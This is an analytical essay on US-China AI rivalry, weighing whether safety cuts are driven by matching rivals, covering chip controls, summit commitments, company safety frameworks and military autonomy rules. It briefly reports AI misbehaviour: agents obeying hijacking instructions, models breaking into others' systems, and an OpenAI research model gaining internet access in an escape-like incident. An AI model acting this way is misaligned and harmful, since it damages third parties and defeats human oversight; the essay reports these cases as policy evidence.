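American government testers have found Chinese models easier to misuse than American ones. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. The gap is too large to dismiss as bias, although the testers work for a government that competes with China. The results are more than a year old, and DeepSeek has released several models since.

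Safety ratings of individual companies divide less clearly by country. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight companies on their safety practices in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, were in the D range, but so were two American companies, Meta and xAI. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, which counts against Chinese companies that test models without disclosing it.

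Chinese developers certainly published little. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, in which only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. Many of the others may have been small models that hardly needed one. In the autumn of 2026, though, several leading companies began to do more:

- Tencent published an 81-page safety document for its Hy4 model, and became the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks.
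- DeepSeek paid an outside group to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.
- Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed.

The companies chose to do these things and could stop. Still, delaying or weakening a model for safety contradicts the claim by advocates of matching that Chinese companies won't do so. Chinese researchers are also looking for the dangers. A safety laboratory in Shanghai tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic ingredients of a loss of control were already appearing.

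On this evidence, Chinese companies have been about as careful as the least careful American ones. An American company that lowered its standards to the Chinese level would also be matching some of its competitors at home, which the US government could regulate.

### What military writers say about unreliable AI

The evidence about China's military is much thinner, because the PLA doesn't publish test results and outsiders rely mainly on what its officers and researchers write. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI and warfare. It found concerns about poor data, weak sensors, insecure networks, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust AI's output.

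These writers seem concerned about failure, and an army has good reason to be, since a weapon that misidentifies its target may kill the army's own troops. But they wrote between about 2017 and 2022, before the current generation of models, and they don't decide what the PLA buys. Complaining about weaknesses is also a way to ask for money to fix them, and that money may speed up deployment.

A country can worry about the reliability of military AI without accepting limits on it. In September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding blueprint for responsible military AI at a summit in Seoul. China attended but didn't endorse it. There is little public evidence on whether the PLA fields systems that the American military would reject as unsafe, so claims that it does are mostly guesses.

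### From AlphaGo to the chip controls

American conduct has clearly influenced China's AI policy, but it is less clear whether it has influenced how much risk China takes. Timing is weaker evidence of a reaction than policy drafts that changed after a foreign move, officials who privately gave that move as their reason, or a response that ended when the move did.

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese world number one. Two months later, China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) found that Chinese military strategists saw AlphaGo's victory over Lee as a turning point because it suggested that AI could handle decisions as complex as those of war.

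However, the Chinese government had already listed AI as a priority in its Internet+ initiative of 2015. It would probably have written some plan for AI without AlphaGo, though AlphaGo probably made the plan more ambitious. Chinese officials were responding to an achievement by DeepMind, a Western company that hadn't dropped a safety limit to reach it, so the episode can't show what China does when a rival becomes less careful.

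The plan alarmed Americans in turn. According to Transformer, the defence contractor Booz Allen and a think tank soon compared the contest to the space race. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Fear of China helped justify the increase, but AI was improving quickly, and the Pentagon would have wanted more of it even without the Chinese plan.

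#### The controls of October 2022

Tension over AI chips began in 2018, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted Chinese access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Paul Triolo explains in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, that American policy had shifted from preventing the misuse of AI to slowing China's progress. The shift was a reaction to China, or at least to a belief about China.

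According to *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024), China responded by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and by announcing a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry in May 2024. Werner sees a feedback loop in which each side's efforts convince the other that it must speed up.

The mineral restrictions look like plain retaliation. The fund is harder to classify because it was China's third in a decade. The Cipher Brief reports well over $150 billion in government chip funding between 2014 and 2030, so the spending began eight years before the controls. But the third fund was about as large as the first two together, which suggests that the controls enlarged an existing programme.

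In early 2025, total Chinese investment in chips dipped slightly, but spending on chipmaking equipment, which the United States and its allies had stopped selling to China, jumped by more than 53%. The export controls therefore seem to have redirected Chinese investment at least as much as they increased it.

Researchers disagree about the overall effect of the restrictions. Phenomenal World (2025) judges them at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. David Feith, who supports the controls, points out that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips their main constraint. Both could be right, since a chip shortage can hold companies back for years while encouraging investment in the factories that will end it.

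#### What happened when Washington loosened them

Loosening export controls is a better test of whether China is reacting to them than tightening them, because a reaction should weaken when its cause does. In December 2025, according to Brookings, President Trump announced that his administration would approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. If China had been building its own chips only because it couldn't buy American ones, it should have bought H200s and slowed that work. Nearly a year later, Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to build out their own supply.

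Beijing may have wanted independence all along. Or the controls may have convinced it that American chips could disappear at any time, and a year of permission wasn't enough to change its mind. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, which would have strengthened that fear. On either explanation, reversing the American policy didn't reverse the Chinese one, so withdrawing the move that started a race may not be enough to end it.

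Bresnick (2026) argues in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that Chinese restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals used throughout the electronics industry, frightened Washington into a less aggressive technology policy. Pressure therefore doesn't always provoke escalation. But Rhodium Group, a research firm, warns of a "snowball effect" in which tougher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

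All these moves concern chips and trade. Evidence that American pressure made Chinese developers less careful is much weaker. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke mention that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and that the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. Both decisions make it harder to share safety research.

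The most direct testimony comes from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, held just after the Trump administration published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The prophecy argument predicts this effect, but the evidence here is one person's remark. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang announced a governance plan that called for AI to be safe and controllable.

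### DeepSeek and the slowdown debate

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 in response to OpenAI's o1. But DeepSeek was also a private company trying to build AGI, and it would surely have released some strong model that year anyway.

On the day the Chinese model R1 appeared, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 proved Trump right, because the order had hampered American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". But Trump had campaigned on revoking the order, so R1 can't have caused the decision, and Sacks was using it to justify something Trump already meant to do.

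Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found that after Zhipu and DeepSeek produced strong models, the Chinese government put more effort into getting businesses to adopt AI. It could have treated DeepSeek's R1 as proof that it could win a race to AGI, and racing must have looked more attractive then than before, so its response is fairly good evidence about its aims.

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's September 2026 call for slower progress by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. Amodei's plan was meant to keep China behind, so Chinese officials had little reason to welcome it. Their reply doesn't show how they would treat an offer to slow down together.

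China would also have its own reason to refuse such an offer. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du observe in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that Washington fears slowing down would let China catch up, while Beijing fears it would leave China further behind. A country that wants to catch up fears falling further behind whether or not its rival is careful.

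Tencent, DeepSeek and the others then introduced new safety measures, which Thorbecke attributes partly to debates abroad and partly to growing pressure at home. The timing fits a reaction to America, because American companies had spent weeks disclosing incidents in which their models broke into other people's systems. It also fits companies preparing for a Chinese law or trying to reassure customers. If Tencent had commissioned its outside evaluations before the American incidents became public, a reaction to America would look like a much weaker explanation.

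Whatever the cause, the measures count against the simplest version of the race-to-the-bottom argument. Chinese companies became more careful while the American president was refusing to tighten regulation. They may have been following American companies rather than the American government. If so, the standards Anthropic and OpenAI set for themselves could influence Chinese practice even without a treaty.

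### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in Washington in September and again in Shenzhen in November. Before the Washington talks, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Xi said that the two countries could and should keep AI "always under human control". Xi was publicly more open to limits than Trump, but he gives up little by talking about them, and the country that is behind would gain most if the country ahead accepted them.

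The September Trump-Xi summit ended without a binding agreement on AI. The two sides agreed to continue an AI dialogue, but Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). The next day, both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

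In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi repeated the call for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump still told reporters that the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". Bessent said on television that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions".

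| Commitment | Who announced it, and how |
|---|---|
| A channel for AI incidents (September) | Both governments, in official statements |
| Faster work on military crisis communications (September) | Both governments, in official statements |
| To communicate more, prevent AI's security risks and keep it under human control (November) | China, in its official account of the talks |
| "Joint guardrails" (November) | Trump, speaking to reporters |
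| Human involvement in major military actions (November) | Bessent, in a television interview |

The commitment that would limit the two armies most, to keep humans in charge of military AI, is one of the least documented. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how it will work. The word "major" in the commitment could exempt a great deal, such as a drone that picks its own targets within a battle that a general has ordered. A clearer precedent is from November 2024, when the White House published an account of a meeting in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

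None of these commitments requires either country to slow down or to test a model before releasing it. The incident channel could still help correct false beliefs. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, a quick message might persuade Beijing that it wasn't an attack. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

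## How democracies have changed their rules with China in view

American leaders often cite China to defend loosening a rule on AI or refusing to make one, but they might have made the same decision anyway, because companies asked for it or because they dislike regulation. China is a better explanation if the rule affects competition with China and changed when Chinese conduct did.

American officials have mostly talked about keeping ahead of China. They have seldom claimed that Chinese developers skip the particular precaution under discussion, although the argument for matching depends on that claim.

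### The AI Action Plan

The fullest statement of American policy is the White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July 2025. It calls for companies to be free of "bureaucratic red tape" so that the United States can keep its global leadership. Among other things, it recommends that federal agencies:

- repeal or revise rules that unnecessarily hinder AI
- limit AI-related funding to states whose AI rules might make the money less effective
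- review the Federal Trade Commission's past investigations and orders, and try to change any orders that unduly burden AI innovation

The plan opens by describing a race, but its passage on deregulation doesn't mention China. Elsewhere the White House quotes Vice President Vance's argument that onerous rules would favour established companies and paralyse a promising technology, an argument that doesn't depend on competition with China.

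The White House also asked for regular comparisons of how widely American, competing and hostile security agencies had adopted AI, and for evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and adherence to Communist Party talking points. Neither would show how much risk Chinese developers take, which American officials would need to know in order to match it. The Commerce Department's testers did measure how easily DeepSeek's models could be misused, but only after the plan came out.

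The plan comes closest to matching China's risk-taking on open-weight models, which leading Chinese companies release more often than leading American ones. The White House wanted American open models to become global standards and said they had "geostrategic value". But it left the decision to release them to each developer, so it was encouraging companies to take a risk they were already free to take. The plan also kept a good deal of safety work, including research on controlling AI systems and tests of frontier models for national security threats.

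Warnings about China haven't always been enough to change the rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the AI race with China, but Congress didn't enact it. When Trump signed an order against state AI laws that December, the administration's stated reason was a domestic one, the cost of complying with many different laws, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a later order.

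### The order that Trump called off

On 21 May 2026, hours before the ceremony, Trump cancelled the signing of an order to rein in AI that Binkley and O'Brien (2026) describe as widely anticipated. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and ruled out anything that would "get in the way of that lead", according to WRTV's *Trump delays AI order signing, cites concern over US tech edge* (2026).

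The administration began considering the order after Anthropic announced Mythos, its model with unusual hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March, called Trump on the day of the signing to object. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who run companies building advanced models, called with similar objections. Nobody has reported that anything new had happened in China.

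Lizzi Lee, a China analyst at the Asia Society, doubted that the order would have made much difference to the race. In The Star's *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep ‘lead’ over China* (2026), Lee said that a light review confined to national security risks probably wouldn't slow leading American laboratories much. A heavier review might have, so there was some basis for fearing what the review could become.

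Twelve days later, Trump signed an executive order on AI security, and a national security memorandum followed within the week. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the two as a turn towards caution after more than a year in which companies faced relatively few restrictions. China's position can hardly have changed in twelve days, so it doesn't explain why Trump rejected the first order and signed the second. The lobbying and the final wording of the June order, which may have been milder, are more promising explanations.

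### Trump's answer to the call for a slowdown

When Amodei and other chief executives called for slower development in September, Trump again pointed to the American lead. He acknowledged that some regulation was necessary but gave no details, and attributed the warnings to "negative forces" worried about "things that won't happen", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

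The next day Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In the same post, he wrote that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI and data centres (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*). On 19 September he promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth (Ma, 2026, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*). In the same announcement, he said the fear that superintelligence could threaten human existence was a hoax (CBS News, 2026, *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*).

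That last remark makes it harder to call this matching. Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax puts the added risk of catastrophe, *r* in the earlier inequality, at roughly zero. Even a small benefit then justifies dropping a limit, whether it comes from beating China, higher share prices or more data centres. Speaker Johnson was closer to the argument for matching. He wanted some guardrails so that AI "doesn't run away", but not if they meant losing the American edge.

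Hyams, who sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails, calls the China argument "a self-serving con" and notes that the same administration reopened sales of Nvidia's chips to China. This is inconsistent, although Nvidia would answer that selling chips keeps the world dependent on American technology. Hyams also points to the financial ties of the loudest advocates for speed.

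Large economic interests also favored speed. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5% of the American economy in 2027. AI stocks fell after the chief executives' statements. With congressional elections in November, the president had reason to worry about that regardless of competition with China.

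### Whether deregulation buys a lead

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the policy of giving up oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri doesn't dispute that the race exists, but argues that deregulation would make a country safer only if three assumptions hold: that a lead lasts, that regulation slows companies down a great deal, and that getting ahead without safeguards improves national security.

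Abiri disputes the first assumption, citing a fall in the gap between the best American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This gap measures performance, which doesn't convert directly into time, and Anthropic still put the American lead at several months in May 2026. If leads do disappear quickly, as Abiri suggests, a country that loses one by regulating can expect to recover it, which reduces both the advantage of deregulating and the disadvantage of regulating.

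Much of the research behind Abiri's second point is about environmental rules. One review that Abiri cites found that their effects on competitiveness were generally small, and Abiri credits such rules with helping to create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. Cars are an imperfect comparison, because a carmaker can sell its current model while it develops a cleaner one, whereas a safety test may delay the only product that matters. Still, small effects would be reassuring for AI too. A rule that slowed American companies by 5% would delay them by about 18 days a year, and a lead of several months could last a long time at that rate.

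The third part of the argument is the strongest. Abiri expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, then to spread the ability to make biological weapons, and finally to leave developers with systems they can't control. Many of these dangers would come from American models, and American rules could reduce them whatever China did. Those rules would do less to stop a terrorist who could download an equally capable Chinese model, so the argument is most convincing while American models are ahead.

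Abiri's title also implies that American and Chinese deregulation drive each other. China's influence on American deregulation is easy to document, but the safety measures that Chinese companies added in the autumn of 2026 count against the idea that American deregulation drives deregulation in China.

### Clauses that let a company follow its competitors

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list the capabilities they consider dangerous and the precautions they will take when a model has them. Several of these frameworks let the company match a competitor's risk-taking by relaxing those precautions if the competitor goes ahead without them.

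OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has the most detailed clause. When OpenAI announced the framework, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed and judge that loosening its own safeguards wouldn't add meaningfully to it. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) reported that new rules were on the way, so these conditions may have changed.

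Suppose a Chinese company released an open-weight model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. OpenAI might then argue that strict filters on its own equally capable model protected nobody, since an attacker would use the Chinese one. Anthropic gave this reason in its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2024 and 2025, where it wrote that it might lower its safeguards "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If Anthropic did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

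The reasoning is sound for misuse, because an attacker needs only the least protected model, but it doesn't apply to loss of control. If two careless laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of their AI, the chance that at least one does is 9.75%, so the second laboratory nearly doubles the risk. A company that excuses its recklessness by pointing to a competitor's would have to show that the competitor had already created the same danger, as in Polborn's model, rather than a separate one.

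OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than its competitor does little to limit the damage. OpenAI could be only slightly stricter, and its standard would fall again whenever the least careful company lowered its own. Small cuts like these start the decline in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If every company kept such a promise, none could undercut the rest, so the clause is dangerous mainly when some companies haven't made the promise.

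The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. Google presented its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google could cite a general lack of safeguards elsewhere without pointing to a particular release, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether the condition had been met.

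Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. TIME reported that the new policy committed the company to delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that promises by one company made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The older clause let Anthropic relax its requirements only after a competitor had done something dangerous, whereas the new commitment to delay can lapse when a competitor draws level, even if that competitor is careful.

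This is one of the clearest cases of a developer loosening a limit because of its rivals, but those rivals were not specifically Chinese. The clauses refer to other developers, and Anthropic's closest rivals are American. Martin describes Anthropic and OpenAI as caught in a prisoner's dilemma with each other while both were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. According to Channels Television, Anthropic wrote in June that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped. An American law that bound all the country's AI companies could remove much of that pressure without Chinese agreement.

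Anthropic has also adopted limits alone. In September it offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and the offer didn't depend on what anyone else did. Letting evaluators in delays the company much less than refusing to train a model would, which may be why it was able to go first.

### Autonomous weapons

American policy on autonomous weapons has never included a ban that the country could drop. The Pentagon adopted Directive 3000.09 in 2012, years before China published its plan to lead the world in AI, and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The directive covers weapons that can choose and attack targets without further human intervention as well as some that depend more on an operator, and it permits both on conditions:

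1. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
2. Testers must check that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If it can't do what its operators intend, it must stop or ask for instructions.
3. A change to how the weapon operates, for example through machine learning, means testing it again.
4. For some weapons, three senior officials must approve development, and three must approve fielding.

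The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior approvals in cases of "urgent military need". Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver. A rival's new weapon could create such a need, but the directive doesn't limit waivers to that situation.

American officials have also said for years that the country "may be compelled" to develop fully autonomous weapons if its competitors do. That would match competitors' capabilities but not necessarily relax American rules. A weapon built in response to a Chinese one would still have to pass the required tests, unless officials waived them to save time.

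The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons in its final report of March 2021. It thought that properly tested weapons could comply with the laws of war if a human commander authorised their use. It also pointed out that states had no agreed definition of the weapons and no good way to verify a ban, and it expected any promise from Russia or China to be empty.

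Only the last reason depends on who the rival is, and a trustworthy verification system would have removed it. The American government has also argued since 2018 that automated targeting could hit military objectives more accurately and kill fewer civilians, and someone who believes that would want the weapons even if China gave them up. The commission did want Russia and China to join the United States in promising that only people would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, so it didn't distrust every commitment they might make.

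#### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

Hegseth's sentence about the risks of "imperfect alignment" comes from the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, issued on 9 January. It appears under the words "Speed Wins" and begins "We must accept that". He followed it with orders meant to speed up deployment. Suppliers should get their newest models into military use within 30 days of public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that aren't set by statute, and officials must approach risk "as if we were at war".

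Hegseth, who heads the world's most expensive armed forces, explicitly decided here to accept more risk for speed. The strategy refers to "adversaries" and an "AI arms race" without naming a rival country, and it assumes that the United States is ahead. It also doesn't claim that any adversary deploys AI with worse alignment, although its classified annexes might. Hegseth's argument therefore rests on the value of speed and doesn't use the first premise of the argument for matching, which is that the rival takes the risk. A government could make the same argument even if its opponent were slow and careful.

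The strategy could conflict with Directive 3000.09. If a weapon depended on a frontier model that the Pentagon replaced every month, testers might have to start again each time. They could automate much of the work, test less thoroughly or ask for a waiver. Most military uses of AI aren't weapons and fall outside the directive, so the conflict may be rare for now. In May the Pentagon announced agreements to put eight companies' AI on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the national security memorandum.

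That memorandum, issued in June, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the memorandum also calls for testing AI systems for security and reliability, and bars their use for unlawful surveillance. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* quotes the memorandum as aiming to "responsibly accelerate" military AI. An update could therefore tighten or loosen the rules.

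Officials don't always describe the existing rules accurately. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official cited the directive and said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". But the Congressional Research Service explains that the directive requires human judgment about how, when and where to use a weapon, and doesn't require a person to control the weapon. A foreign government trying to gauge US restraint would get a different answer from each. Some members of Congress want firmer limits, and a Senate panel approved a set in the summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

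#### Who declined to sign

The international summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, are an unusually good test of whether the United States refuses to accept limits because China does. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the summit's non-binding blueprint, although China didn't. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, both countries declined to sign the declaration. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine.

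China refused both times, but the American position changed. The most obvious difference is that Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Donald Trump was in 2026. Two more years of Chinese progress in military AI might have changed a Democratic president's mind, but the declaration had no legal force and signing it would have had few drawbacks.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said at the summit that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to tie their own hands against their adversaries. The Netherlands still signed the principles. Ukraine also signed, although it was at war with a much larger authoritarian state and had more reason than almost any other country to fear falling behind. But the principles weren't binding, so Ukraine gave up very little, and its signature doesn't show that it would accept a treaty.

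In November, states met in Geneva to discuss what *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) describes as a possible basis for an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. As the meeting opened, the United States and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules, according to *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026). American opposition to such rules predates this administration and rests partly on the belief that the weapons can be more precise.

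### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Hegseth's January strategy also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, so that suppliers could no longer forbid uses the law allowed. Anthropic, whose Claude models were among the few the military could use on classified systems, refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and in fully automated weapons, according to NOTUS.

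On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk (Ma 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*). Anthropic sued Hegseth and his department in March.

Competition with China explains little of this dispute. A ban on using Claude to watch Americans doesn't slow the United States against China. The limit on automated weapons could matter in a war, for example if Chinese drones reacted faster than American ones that had to wait for a person. But the Pentagon was insisting at the time that a human stays in the loop. If that was true, Anthropic's limit barely restricted the Pentagon, and the dispute was over whether a supplier or the government sets such limits.

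Domestic politics also played a large part. Trump called Anthropic's leaders "Leftwing nut jobs" who were trying to "STRONG-ARM" the department. Kahn (2026), in *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government*, traces the conflict to the company's decision not to follow the new rules of Trump's Washington.

Anthropic also had authoritarian states in mind, but drew the opposite conclusion. Platformer connects Anthropic's limits to Amodei's fear that AI could remove one of the last restraints on autocrats, their need for people to carry out orders. That fear gives a company a reason to refuse certain uses to any government, including its own. The Pentagon denied that the dispute was about the two limits.

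By June President Trump's tone toward Anthropic had changed. The Commerce Department ordered the company to get approval before letting foreign nationals use its most advanced models, and it complied. Trump then said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that he didn't see it as a threat to national security, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). His remark didn't settle what a supplier may forbid, but by December Anthropic and five other companies were working with the White House on a voluntary safety agreement.

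### Limits that companies and governments tightened

In March 2025, OpenAI warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Yet the company later made some of the biggest sacrifices for the sake of restraint. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), its strongest models now train without live internet access, and its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

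OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

OpenAI did all this without a Chinese promise to do the same, and while the president was arguing against a slowdown. The two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Epoch AI, a research group, found that this model roughly tied with Anthropic's best on a scale that combines many tests. A company can apparently cancel a release and still be near the front a few weeks later, although OpenAI might have been further ahead if the first model had been safe to release.

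The incidents explain OpenAI's restraint better than any view of China does. Its agents had already attacked other companies, and another escape would have brought lawsuits and regulation. Sam Altman also said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares. Competition usually pushes companies to hurry, but a company can lose more from a public disaster than from releasing a product late.

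The government moved in the same direction, though less far. On 29 September, ten days after promising not to hinder the industry, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI.) Its commitments are voluntary. Under deadlines announced in December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

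The Accord doesn't require anyone to slow down, so Trump could sign it without giving up his position on China. But he also accepted auditors and safety teams, the kind of oversight that opponents of regulation had called a gift to China. The American lead was no more secure than it had been in May. In the meantime, the public had become alarmed about AI agents, and several chief executives had themselves asked for restraint. These domestic pressures moved policy towards caution while the rivalry with China continued.

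### Europe

The European Union has delayed some of its rules and added others. Its AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed those duties by 16 months for some systems, to December 2027, and by 12 months for others, to August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment also banned AI apps that create fake nude images of people, and the ban took effect on 2 December.

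European officials worry about falling behind. In April 2025 the European Commission said it wanted Europe to become a global leader in AI, and Abiri lists this declaration among the signs that competition has taken over AI policy. But the Commission justified the delay mainly on the grounds that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. A rule about software for screening job applicants also has little to do with who builds the most capable model first.

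If competition influenced the delay, American competition mattered at least as much as Chinese competition. American companies dominate the European AI market, OpenAI suggested in 2023 that it might leave if European rules were too strict, and Abiri describes the Trump administration pressing its allies to deregulate. An ally can therefore also start a race to the bottom, in which one democracy loosens its rules in response to another.

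## Limits that do not depend on the rival

OpenAI made its safeguards depend on its competitors' behavior when it reserved the right to relax them if a competitor released a dangerous model. Many limits don't depend on what a rival does. For example, an army that forbids torture still has its reason for the ban when the enemy tortures prisoners. People who want democracies to set AI limits independently of China give moral, political and prudential reasons, and each kind of reason supports different limits.

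### "If we don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Polish translation, Glover, 2003) examines the excuse that if I don't do something wrong, someone else will. Its main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the research, but correctly points out that someone else will do it otherwise. If that is a good excuse, it would seem to excuse almost any wrong, including contract killing, since another killer can usually be hired.

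Glover judges actions by their consequences, so he has to object by pointing to consequences the scientist has overlooked, not by calling the work wrong in itself. The scientist could have done something more useful. Refusing on principle also makes weapons research a little less respectable among colleagues and lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite.

Glover thinks people often underrate "spirals", in which the number of people doing something affects how many others do it. In a run on a currency, for example, each sale lowers confidence and leads to more sales. Nobody can predict where a spiral will start, so anyone who cares about consequences has to allow for the possibility of one. A race to the bottom in AI safety would be a spiral, and a company that says its own cut to safety makes no difference is ignoring the cuts other companies may make in response.

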